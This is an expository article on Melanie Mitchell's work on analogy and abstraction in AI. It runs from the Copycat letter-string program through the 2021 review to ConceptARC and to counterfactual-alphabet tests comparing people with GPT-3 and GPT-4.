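# Melanie Mitchell's research on abstraction and analogy in AI

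## From Copycat to the 2021 review

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist and the James B. Alley Jr. Professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. She was teaching high school mathematics in New York when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, and decided to enter the field, according to a July 2021 interview in Quanta Magazine, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. She persuaded Hofstadter to give her an internship, joined his new laboratory at the University of Michigan and spent six years working with him on a program called Copycat, which became the subject of her 1990 doctorate. Her *Curriculum Vita* lists a series of posts at the Santa Fe Institute from 1992. She returned there as a professor in 2020.

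Mitchell studies abstraction and analogy. An abstraction is a general idea, such as "inside" or "same", that applies to many situations that look different. Making an analogy means seeing that the parts of two different situations are related in the same way. Mitchell's usual example is the idea of a bridge. Someone who knows bridges over rivers also understands a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and the phrase "bridging the gender gap", though none of these involves a physical bridge. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) describes abstraction as the extension of a concept to new situations, and analogy as the process that drives it. A vision program can correctly label a photograph of the Golden Gate as "a bridge" without being able to extend the concept in this way. In her research, Mitchell therefore keeps asking how far a correct answer shows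 that a system has grasped a general idea.

### Letter strings as a small test world

Hofstadter devised a type of puzzle called the letter-string analogy to study this. An easy one is "abc changes to abd; what does ijk change to?" Almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet". Someone could also take the rule to be "replace the rightmost letter by d" and answer ijd, but few people do, and even they tend to find it unconvincing.

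In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) then pose a harder problem: if aabc changes to aabd, what does ijkk change to? Applying the rule literally gives ijkl, which ignores the doubled k. Many people prefer ijll, replacing the concept "letter" with the related concept "group of letters". A few people also account for the doubled a in aabc. They match aa with kk, and therefore c with i, and read the second string backwards. Its letters then descend, so "successor" becomes "predecessor" and the answer is hjkk.

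Hofstadter uses the term "conceptual slippage" for this kind of replacement, in which one concept gives way to a related one so that two situations match. Slippage needs a reason, and nothing in the puzzle with ijk suggests reading the string backwards, so the answer hjk would strike most people as bizarre.

In *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) compared the choice of letters to the way physicists idealise a problem, and called the letter world "frictionless". The successor relation stands in for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "neighbour of", and a run like abc stands in for any chunk held together by such relations, such as a family. They left out the sounds and shapes of letters, the words they spell, and arithmetical facts such as that t comes eleven places after i. This left little enough that they could write down all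 the knowledge the program started with. They maintained that the program's mechanisms were general and that the alphabet was incidental.

### How Copycat works

Copycat has three main parts and one controlling number.

The Slipnet is Copycat's permanent store of concepts, a network of roughly 60 nodes that include the 26 letters, "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost", "group", "sameness" and "opposite". Each node has an activation level, which measures how relevant the concept currently is to the puzzle. Activation spreads to neighbouring nodes and decays with time. Links join related concepts, and the shorter a link, the more likely a slippage between the two. Link lengths change during a run. For example, the link between "successor" and "predecessor" is labelled "opposite", which is itself a node. When that node becomes active, all the links with its label shrink, which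 makes slippages from "successor" to "predecessor" and from "left" to "right" easier.

Each concept also has a fixed "conceptual depth", a number the designers assigned based on how far they judged the concept to be from anything directly visible. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deeper concepts lose activation more slowly and are less likely to slip.

At the start of a run, the Workspace contains only the puzzle's letters and information about which ones stand at the ends of their strings. The program then adds bonds between neighbouring letters (in ijkk, j is the successor of i, and the two k's are the same), groups of bonded letters, and bridges that pair an object in one string with its counterpart in another. A bridge records what the two objects have in common and which slippages the pairing requires.

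Small pieces of code called codelets do all the building, and no central routine directs the run. Scout codelets estimate whether a possible structure is promising, and effector codelets build or destroy structures. The program keeps codelets in a pool called the Coderack, gives each an urgency value, and picks the next one at random, with the odds weighted by urgency. This lets it explore many readings of the puzzle at once, and the better ones faster, whereas always running the most urgent codelet would shut out the rest. Codelets and concept nodes influence each other. When a codelet builds a successor bond, the "successor" node gains activation, and an active node adds codelets to the pool that search for more examples of its concept.

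The temperature, a number from 0 to 100, controls how random the program's choices are. It is high when the Workspace contains little coherent structure and low when it contains a lot. Suppose one object is twice as salient as another. At a middling temperature, a codelet is twice as likely to pick the more salient object. At a very high temperature the two are almost equally likely to be picked, while at a very low one the odds are much better than two to one. The search is therefore more random at first and becomes more focused as an interpretation takes shape. Hofstadter and Mitchell realised later that the final temperature could also serve as a rough rating of the answer, since a low value means that a lot of consistent structure supports it.

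### The case of xyz

The best-known Copycat puzzle is "abc changes to abd; what does xyz change to?" The obvious rule fails because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but the designers made the alphabet non-circular so that the solver would have to look at the strings another way.

Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, a conference paper of 1989, printed a run in which the program found one:

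1. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets begin to bond neighbouring letters and build a bridge between c and z, since both are rightmost. The temperature drops to 76 and then to 71.
2. The program groups abc and xyz as rising sequences, pairs off their letters in order and forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". The temperature falls almost to zero.
3. The rule produces no answer, because z has no successor. The temperature jumps back to 100, which makes existing structures easy to break. The node for z, as the source of the failure, becomes highly active, and activation spreads from it to "last in the alphabet" and on to "first in the alphabet".
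4. After some fruitless attempts, codelets build a bridge between a and z. It rests on two slippages, from "first" to "last" and from "leftmost" to "rightmost".
5. Under the influence of that bridge the program regroups xyz as a sequence that descends from right to left. "Successor" slips to "predecessor" and the temperature falls again, through 60.
6. With "rightmost" now slipped to "leftmost" as well, the translated rule is "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The x becomes w, and the answer is wyz.

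Mitchell and Hofstadter reported that Copycat rarely found wyz, and that on most runs it either never built the bridge between a and z or soon destroyed it. They gave no counts but named three more common answers.

| Answer | Rule behind it | Frequency in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter by d | more common |
| xyz | Replace every c by d | more common |
| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor | more common |
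| wyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor | rare |

In another puzzle, abc changes to abd and the solver has to change mrrjjj in the same way. Over about 650 runs, Copycat gave nine different answers, each rated by its final temperature, with lower being better. The most frequent answer, mrrkkk, had an average final temperature of 42. A rarer answer, mrrjjjj, averaged only 14. It comes from counting the letters in each group. The groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3, so changing abc to abd corresponds to changing 1-2-3 to 1-2-4. Mitchell and Hofstadter noted in their 1990 paper that the answers the program reached most often were not the ones it rated best. They also warned against comparing its frequencies strictly with people's, because they had not tried to model how people handle letters in particular.

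Copycat is attractive to anyone asking what lies behind a correct answer, because an observer can stop a run and see which concepts are active and which slippages support the answer. These observations do not by themselves explain why the program succeeds in general. Burns and Holyoak (1994) granted that Copycat had some success in its restricted domain, including in comparisons with human data, but found it unclear what factors accounted for that success.

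### The quarrel with structure-mapping

Copycat's main rival was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that the psychologist Dedre Gentner and her colleagues introduced in 1986. It implements a theory she proposed in 1983, that people understand an analogy by lining up the relations in two situations. SME receives each situation as a ready-made set of logical statements. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the method with "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky". The program first matches the relation "chased", then pairs the participants by role, Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. A one-to-one rule prevents Fluffy from also matching Fluffy. When several mappings are possible, SME prefers the one with the most connected system of relations, especially relations such as "causes" that tie others together. If one situation contains a statement that the other lacks, SME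 can carry it across as an inference. For example, it can use a partial match between water and heat, and the fact that a difference in pressure makes water flow, to infer that a difference in temperature makes heat flow.

Hofstadter's group objected that people do most of the work before such a program starts, when they write the statements it will match. Mitchell repeated the argument in 2021, using Joe Biden's description of himself as a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. The statements could represent the Golden Gate as an object with the property of being a bridge, or "bridge" as a relation between the Golden Gate, San Francisco and Marin County. A three-way relation will not match a two-way relation between Biden and the next generation, so whoever writes the statements settles in advance whether the program can find the analogy. Copycat builds its descriptions and matches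 them at the same time, and each process affects the other.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that two processes can interact and still be worth studying separately. They pointed to Phineas, a larger program that used SME as one component in building theories of physical systems. They noted that other programs had computed some of SME's inputs. They also noted that SME had in some cases worked on descriptions much larger than Copycat's. Finally, they considered the idea of analogy as "high-level perception" too vague to be a technical proposal.

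The reply holds up well on some points. Mitchell's 2021 complaint that SME searches semi-exhaustively through possible matches fits the original program, but by 1998 Forbus and colleagues were already using a faster method that merges partial matches greedily. Hand-written input has also become less of an issue. Gentner and Forbus report that other systems have computed most of SME's input descriptions over the past two decades. The objection about meaning still stands. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that structure-mapping programs had no internal model of "revolves around", which was "just a symbol" to be matched.

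Copycat is only partly better off here. It builds its own description of each puzzle, but from concepts, links and depths that Hofstadter and Mitchell chose with such puzzles in mind. Mitchell acknowledged this and other limits in the review. Copycat never learned a new concept, and every run began from the same state, so nothing carried over from one puzzle to the next. It received both situations to be compared and never had to recall a relevant one from memory. Its architecture and settings were complicated and "somewhat ad hoc". The *Metacat Home Page*, which describes a successor program, adds that Copycat lacked insight into how it had arrived at its answers. Copycat also worked only on letter strings. Its creators regarded this domain as a model of thinking in general, but Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that they had no answer for how to scale the program up to domains that people care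 about.

### The 2021 review

By 2021 AI research had moved on to neural networks that learn from large sets of examples. In her review in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, Mitchell compared these deep learning systems with the older symbolic programs and with a newer approach called probabilistic program induction.

Symbolic programs such as SME have the advantage that people can read their reasoning, and they can also do well on tests. Lovett and colleagues built SME into a system for Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver chooses which of eight candidates fills the one blank square in a three-by-three grid of figures. The system solved 56 of the 60 problems in the standard version. But people had already divided the images into objects for it, and its designers had supplied the list of attributes and relations to look for. Mitchell argues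 that symbolic methods rely on such prepared knowledge and break easily when a situation does not fit it.

A deep network can learn directly from pixels, without prepared knowledge, but it needs a huge number of examples. Sixty Raven's problems are far too few to train on, so Barrett and colleagues wrote a program to generate more than a million similar ones. Their best network reached 63 percent on new problems of the same kind, where guessing would give 12.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspected that those problems were too much alike, and in 2019 they produced a more varied set of 70,000, called RAVEN, on which the same network scored 15 percent. Their own best method scored about 60 percent, and college students scored about 84 percent. Other groups soon raised the machine scores.

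Hu and colleagues then found a flaw in how RAVEN's answer choices were generated. The program made each of the seven wrong answers by changing a single attribute of the right one, such as its shape, size or shading, so most of the eight candidates had the correct value for any given attribute. A solver could therefore choose the candidate that combined the most common shape, size and shading without looking at the grid. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained a network on the eight answers alone, and it scored about 90 percent.

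This is a clear example of a shortcut, a pattern that lets a system answer test questions correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. The experiment showed that a shortcut was available and sufficient, but not that earlier networks, which had seen the whole puzzle, relied on it. Stronger evidence came when Hu and colleagues rebuilt the answer choices to remove the bias, and some methods that had done well on RAVEN did much worse. Mitchell concluded that accuracy alone can mislead. She also had an objection that would apply even if the puzzles had no flaws. Raven's test is supposed to measure a general skill that people bring to it, and long practice on the test would spoil the measurement. If a network has trained on tens of thousands of such puzzles and can do nothing else, its score is little evidence of general ability.

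Probabilistic program induction needs far fewer examples. It treats a concept as a short program or rule and searches for the most probable one. Lake and colleagues applied it in 2015 to handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, representing each character as a procedure for drawing it. After seeing one example of a new character, their system picked out another instance of it from 20 candidates at least as well as people did, and judges could not usually tell its drawings from human ones.

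Depeweg and colleagues used a similar method on Bongard problems, in which the solver has to say what distinguishes six pictures on the left from six on the right. They scored a candidate rule R by Bayes' rule:

P(R | E, G) ∝ P(E | R) × P(R | G)

Here E is the set of twelve pictures and G is a grammar that defines which rules the system can express. P(E | R) is 1 if the rule is true of every picture on one side and none on the other, and if the pictures contain the things the rule mentions; otherwise it is 0. P(R | G) is higher for shorter rules. The system could sample up to 300,000 rules for each problem. Its vocabulary could describe 39 of the 100 problems in the original collection, and it solved 35 of those.

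Those numbers illustrate the strengths and weaknesses Mitchell saw in the approach. The rules are readable and reusable, and the system needs no large training set. But people have to write the grammar, and a grammar rich enough to describe the other 61 problems would make an already long search longer. She also doubted whether a concept in the form of a program could be as flexible as human concepts are.

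### Proposals for better tests

Researchers had developed and tested each system on its own kind of puzzle, so Mitchell found it hard to judge how much general progress the field had made. Much of her advice was therefore about measurement.

She recommended staying with idealised puzzles, because people read far more into words or photographs than the machine has processed, and so overestimate the machine. She argued that the puzzles should draw only on core knowledge, the basic notions people have from early in life, such as objects, number and simple spatial relations. She acknowledged an opposing view that general abilities in abstraction and analogy can develop only in systems exposed to much richer data or experience.

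Several proposals aimed to prevent shortcuts. Tasks should require little or no training on similar tasks. Solvers should produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list, which would have ruled out the shortcut that Hu and colleagues found in RAVEN. People, rather than a program, should write the problems, which should be kept hidden from developers and replaced regularly.

Mitchell's remaining proposals concerned scoring. She wanted researchers to test a system in several domains and to measure its robustness, meaning whether its accuracy holds when a problem changes in ways that should not matter. A system that recognises "steadily increasing" in one puzzle should also recognise it with distracting detail added, in a more abstract form, and in a longer sequence. Copycat has a mixed record by these standards. It produced its own answers and needed no training, but it worked in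 only one domain.

Mitchell concluded in 2021 that no AI system was "anywhere close to a capability of forming humanlike abstractions or analogies". On ARC, a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet had published in 2019, the best programs in a public contest had scored about 20 percent. In the Quanta Magazine interview that July, she said that some people would argue that language models like GPT-3 would eventually learn to abstract if they had enough data, but that she did not think so. The review offered little direct evidence on that point, because the neural networks it examined most closely had been trained specifically on Raven's-style puzzles.

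## ConceptARC and the comparison of people with GPT-4

After the 2021 review, Mitchell's group began testing people and machines on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet wrote its 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 hidden. The set already followed several of the review's recommendations and was too small to train a neural network on.

### How an ARC puzzle works

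An ARC puzzle starts with a few demonstrations, each a pair of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, called the test grid.

Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, used a very simple puzzle to show the format to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. One of its demonstrations looks like this, with G for a green cell and a dot for a black one:

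```
Input            Output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. G . . . .      . . G . . .
. G G G . .      . . G G G .
. . . G . .      . . . . G .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

The green shape moves one cell to the right and nothing else changes. The test grid contains a pink L instead. The right answer is a six-by-six grid with the pink L one cell further to the right. A solver who thought the rule applied only to green cells, or only to the original shape, would not know how to move the pink L.

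Chollet (2019) set the rules for ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A grid can be any size up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours, and a puzzle has 3.3 demonstrations on average. The solver chooses the size of the answer grid and the colour of every cell, all of which must be correct. Chollet allowed three attempts per test grid, with "correct" or "incorrect" as the only feedback. He thought three were enough to allow for slightly ambiguous puzzles and slips in filling in the grid. The current rules allow two (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

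Many ARC puzzles are harder than the moving shape. In a blog post from before GPT-4's release, *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, Mitchell described one in which the solver recolours objects by shape. L-shapes become blue, U-shapes pink and h-shapes red, whatever their size, position or rotation. The solver has to see connected cells as one object and recognise the same shape in different orientations.

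Both abilities belong to what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, which covers objects, small numbers, simple geometry, and agents that pursue goals. Chollet based ARC on this list. He designed the puzzles for solvers who know, for example, that an object still exists when another one covers part of it and that one object can affect another by touching it, and who can compare quantities up to about ten. He was less sure that solvers need to know about goals, though this knowledge probably helps because many puzzles look like the start and end of a purposeful action.

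Children typically have these notions before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Chollet considered ARC a fair way to compare people with machines because language and facts about the world should give no advantage.

### Many variations on one concept

A solver that gets a counting puzzle right may have counted, or it may have found some other pattern that happened to fit those few grids. ARC results can't distinguish the two, because each puzzle follows a different rule and no group of puzzles systematically varies a single concept.

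In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argued that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts, and that researchers should therefore test a system on many variations of one concept. A person who sees a chain-link fence as a barrier can usually see an import tariff as one too. Observers tend to assume the same of a machine, but Odouard and Mitchell warned that there is no good reason for this assumption.

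The usual test in machine learning does little to correct this. Developers split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so a shortcut that works on the training set tends to work on the test set too.

Odouard and Mitchell tried their method on RAVEN, the large set of computer-generated Raven's puzzles. They trained two neural networks on 30,000 of these puzzles and tested them on 10,000 more. Then they wrote new puzzles by hand, 210 about sameness and 80 about progression.

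| Network | Ordinary test puzzles | Sameness | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

SCL, the better network, solved a sameness puzzle in which the colour stayed constant along each row, but failed one in which each square's inner figure had the same shape as its outer figure. The flaw in RAVEN's answer choices cannot explain the high scores on ordinary puzzles, because both networks rated each candidate answer without comparing it to the others. A limitation of the experiment is that Odouard and Mitchell had not yet tested people on the new puzzles, though they believed people would find them easy.

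Odouard and Mitchell also ran a small trial with ARC, testing the program that had come second in a 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The program had solved 19 percent of the contest's hidden puzzles. With three guesses per puzzle, it solved 4 of 14 variations on "top and bottom" (29 percent) and 1 of 12 variations on "boundary" (8 percent). They offered these figures only to illustrate the method.

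### Building ConceptARC

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, turned the method into a full test. They picked 16 concepts that occurred in ARC, such as "copy", "count" and "inside and outside", and wrote ten new tasks for each. Every task has three test grids, for a total of 480 grids.

Three examples show how much the tasks about sameness vary. In one, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, the solver keeps lines that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid in half, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they are not.

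Moskvichev and colleagues deliberately made the tasks easy for people. Many of Chollet's puzzles are hard even for humans, and progress can go unnoticed on a test that machines almost always fail. They also wrote every task by hand, because they doubted that a program could generate interesting variations on a concept without already understanding it. A few tasks are ambiguous, and a few can be solved with a shortcut, such as copying the test grid. But one shortcut is unlikely to work on most of a group of 30 test grids, so a high score for the group is much better evidence of understanding than a single right answer.

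The researchers recruited 482 people through the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They excluded 55 for giving empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers, and 12 for failing at least two of the "minimal" tasks, which were extremely simple and served as attention checks. The exclusions were reasonable, since a participant could always finish faster by pretending to fail, but as a result the human scores describe people who were trying. Most of the remaining 415 worked on 17 tasks each, which they saw as pictures. Typically, 8 to 14 people attempted each test grid.

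The machine solvers were GPT-4 and the two best programs from the Kaggle contest. Both programs search for a chain of ready-made grid operations that reproduces the demonstrations. The winner's author had written 142 such operations, including one that extracts the largest object, and the runner-up had 50. GPT-4 received each grid as rows of numbers, each representing a colour. It worked zero-shot, meaning that it had no solved puzzle in the prompt and no training for this kind of problem. People and machines had three attempts at each test grid.

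### Scores and mistakes

| Concept | People | First-place program | Second-place program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 concepts | 91% | 52% | about 28% | 19% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% | 7% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 23% | 27% |

People found "Order" the hardest concept but still solved more than 80 percent of its test grids. The first-place program's results varied by concept, as one might expect of a program that can only combine the operations its author supplied. The two programs had scored almost the same on the hidden ARC puzzles, at 21 and 19 percent, but their scores were further apart on the easier ConceptARC tasks. The first-place program had the best machine score, but J. S. Wind, who wrote it, did not feel that it had brought anyone closer to artificial general intelligence.

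GPT-4 came last, but Moskvichev and colleagues called its performance impressive for a model that was not designed or trained for such tasks. Its answers were always in the right format, so none was marked wrong merely because of its notation.

Moskvichev and colleagues also examined a sample of people's mistakes. Some were careless, such as an answer grid one row too large. Some people evidently gave up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input. Others clearly understood the idea but made a mistake in applying it. One person copied an object into a blue rectangle, as the task required, but deleted the original. Another correctly extended a line to the edge of the grid but turned the object the line started from into a solid rectangle. On the same two test grids, the first-place program's answers did not seem to reflect the concepts of copying or extending at all. GPT-4's errors were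 also harder to interpret than people's.

Answers must match exactly, so a near miss scores the same as a blank grid. If near misses are common, people's scores understate how often they grasped the concept. But Moskvichev and colleagues did not report how often each kind of error occurred, and a strange answer from a machine is weak evidence of why the machine failed.

### A fuller prompt, and pictures

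Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, since a solver can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Mitchell and colleagues examined two such reasons in November 2023. The original prompt was very sparse and might not have made the task clear to GPT-4. Critics also considered the comparison unfair because people saw pictures while GPT-4 received rows of numbers.

To meet the first objection, they wrote a longer prompt in which they told GPT-4 that a single rule linked the grids, listed ideas that might matter, such as counting, symmetry and containment, and included one solved example, the moving shape described above. If an answer was wrong, they asked for another, up to three guesses in total. They ran GPT-4 on all 480 test grids at two temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

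| GPT-4, text only | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 19% | 25% |
| Longer prompt with a solved example | 33% | 33% |

The objection was partly right. At temperature 0, the new prompt raised the score by 14 percentage points, so the first result had depended on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 rose from 23 to 60 percent on "top and bottom" in two dimensions, but reached only 13 percent on "extract objects". Overall it still scored far below people and below the first-place program, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that another prompt might do better still.

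To address the second objection, they tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. To save money, they gave it only the 48 minimal tasks, again with up to three guesses.

| Solver | Score on the 48 minimal tasks |
|---|---|
| People (all 482 participants) | 95% |
| First-place program | 81% |
| GPT-4, text, temperature 0 | 69% |
| GPT-4, text, temperature 0.5 | 65% |
| GPT-4V, images, no solved example | 25% |
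| GPT-4V, images, one solved example | 23% |

The model therefore did worse with pictures. The solved example did not help either, and several of GPT-4V's wrong answers contained details from it. The last two rows differ by one task, and the example was not the only difference between the two conditions. In the version without an example, Mitchell and colleagues used OpenAI's web application and let the model comment on each demonstration before showing it the next.

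The GPT-4V result is doubtful evidence about abstraction, because a model that misreads the grid will fail whether or not it has the concept. GPT-4V could not reliably convert a picture of a grid into text, so Mitchell and colleagues asked it to describe the answer in words and give its dimensions. They judged each answer by its description, regardless of whether the model had stated the right rule. The text results are better evidence for their conclusion that neither version of GPT-4 had developed robust abstraction abilities at humanlike levels.

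Later models have surpassed these GPT-4 scores. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that one of them scored higher than people on the same tasks in text form.

### The effect of extra attempts

People scored 73 percent in that later comparison, rather than 91. Beger and colleagues took the score from unpublished data of the 2023 study and counted only first attempts. On "count", people scored 61 percent on the first attempt, against 88 percent with three. The sample may also differ somewhat, since Beger and colleagues mention only participants from Prolific, who made up about half of the original group.

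Other studies have found a similar effect on the original ARC puzzles. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles and told them after each attempt whether it was correct.

| Puzzles | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC training set | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| ARC public evaluation set | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

The second attempt helps much more than the third. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports almost the same pattern among 220 people, with a rise of 13.3 percent on the second attempt and a further 4.0 percent on the third. Some of the gain presumably comes from people correcting the slips that Chollet had in mind when he allowed three attempts.

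Human figures from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. The 2023 studies gave people and GPT-4 the same number of attempts, so their scores of 91 and 33 percent are comparable in that respect. A model that has only one attempt should be compared with the human score of 73 percent.

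## Changed alphabets and the dispute over GPT's analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy problem: word analogies, letter strings like those Copycat solved, grids of digits and short stories. GPT-3 had no specific training for these problems, yet on several types it matched or beat the average score of students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The three concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. Mitchell had doubted in 2021 that models like GPT-3 would learn to abstract.

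In each letter-string puzzle, the solver sees one string change and has to make the same change to another. There were six types of change: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a letter that is out of sequence, and sorting the letters. Such puzzles have no single right answer, so Webb, Holyoak and Lu used their own judgement to decide which answer was the abstract one and counted only that as correct. Their critics kept the same scoring so that results could be compared.

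### Reordering the alphabet

In *Response*, a commentary first circulated in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) objected that nobody could be sure the problems were new to GPT-3. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had acknowledged during peer review that GPT-3's training data might include other letter-string puzzles, since a number of web pages discuss them. Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for examples of such puzzles, and it supplied some. They called this evidence circumstantial because ChatGPT was trained on more data than GPT-3.

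To make memorised material less useful, they used what *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, calls counterfactual tasks. Each is a familiar task with one assumption changed, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A model that uses a general procedure should do about as well on both versions, but one whose procedure depends on the usual conditions should do worse on the changed version. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and three other models scored above chance on most changed tasks, but concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures that do not transfer.

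For letter strings, the changed assumption is the order of the alphabet:

| | Normal alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet in the prompt | the usual order, from a to z | all 26 letters shuffled: starts with x y l k w b f z t n and ends with p d i c s e |
| Example | abcd changes to abce | bfzt changes to bfzn |
| Question | What does ijkl change to? | What does pdic change to? |
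| Answer | ijkm | pdis |

In both columns, the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor. In the second column, the solver has to read the letter order from the prompt, where n follows t and s follows c.

Hodel and West combined this alphabet with larger steps, so that a letter might change to the one two places further on. GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before only at deleting a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet. Webb had expected people to find the changed problems much harder too, but the accuracy of 121 students at the University of Washington stayed high. Hodel and West used this result only to show that the problems were reasonable. They pointed out that adults would probably outscore children on them, but that nobody would conclude from this that children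 cannot reason about new problems.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave 136 people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 analogy problems with altered alphabets. Some alphabets had 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and two short ones used non-letter symbols.

A model could fail such a problem because it had not understood that a new alphabet applied. Following Wu and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell therefore added comprehension checks, in which they showed the model an alphabet and asked which letter came after, or before, a given one. When the pair included a moved letter, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99 percent of the time and the previous one at least 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was less reliable, and with two letters moved it got the previous letter right in only 49 percent of those cases.

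People's accuracy on the analogies stayed fairly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell with reordered letters and fell sharply again with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75 percent, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. These gaps don't measure the effect of changing the alphabet, because the models already did worse than people on the normal one.

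Lewis and Mitchell also classified samples of wrong answers. About 39 percent of people's errors followed a different but valid rule, such as "replace the last letter by e", compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the normal alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which people rarely did. This error is more direct evidence than a low score that familiar material influenced the models.

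### Harder strings, digit matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell's fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and in final form in 2025. It covered three of the four original kinds of problem. Lewis and Mitchell left out word analogies, which they thought language models could solve easily because of how the models represent words.

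For letter strings, they kept the results on simple problems and added harder problems, in which the second string differs from the first in up to three further ways. For example, it may have doubled letters, run backwards or contain distracting x's. In a problem with doubled letters, if abcd changes to abce, then iijjkkll should change to iijjkkmm.

| Further differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
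|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

The near tie between people and GPT-3 in the second row is misleading. People's average includes symbol alphabets, on which their accuracy dropped substantially, but GPT-3's does not, because the model was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell ran those problems. The drop shows that people's robustness had limits. On the hardest problems, all scores were low and changing the alphabet made little difference.

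Digit matrices are grids of numbers that Webb, Holyoak and Lu modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices. In an easy one, the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, so the answer is 6. Lewis and Mitchell made two variants. In one, the blank could be in any cell instead of always being at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. They tested 301 people and two models:

| Solver | Original format | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
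|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Both models scored higher than people in the original format, but their scores fell by about 33 points when the blank moved. Replacing numbers with symbols hardly changed the scores of the models or people. This favours Webb, Holyoak and Lu, because a model that relied on memorised number sequences should have had trouble with arbitrary symbols. However, the symbol problems left out rising and falling sequences, since symbols have no natural order.

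The 18 story problems came from a 1993 study by Gentner and colleagues. In one, a mule finds some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to check, but cannot reach them. The solver has to choose between two stories about a girl in a record shop, which have the same characters and objects but differ in what causes what. In the correct one, she suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but cannot afford them. In the other, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring.

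| Stories | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct story listed first | 100% (18 of 18) | 78% |
| Correct story listed second | 72% (13 of 18) | 78% |
| Both orders together | 86% | 78% |
| Both orders, correct story paraphrased | 72% | 70% |

GPT-4 did better than people overall, but its accuracy depended on the order of the answers. Lewis and Mitchell found the same bias in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's earlier data, where GPT-4 chose correctly 16 of 18 times in one order and 11 of 18 in the other.

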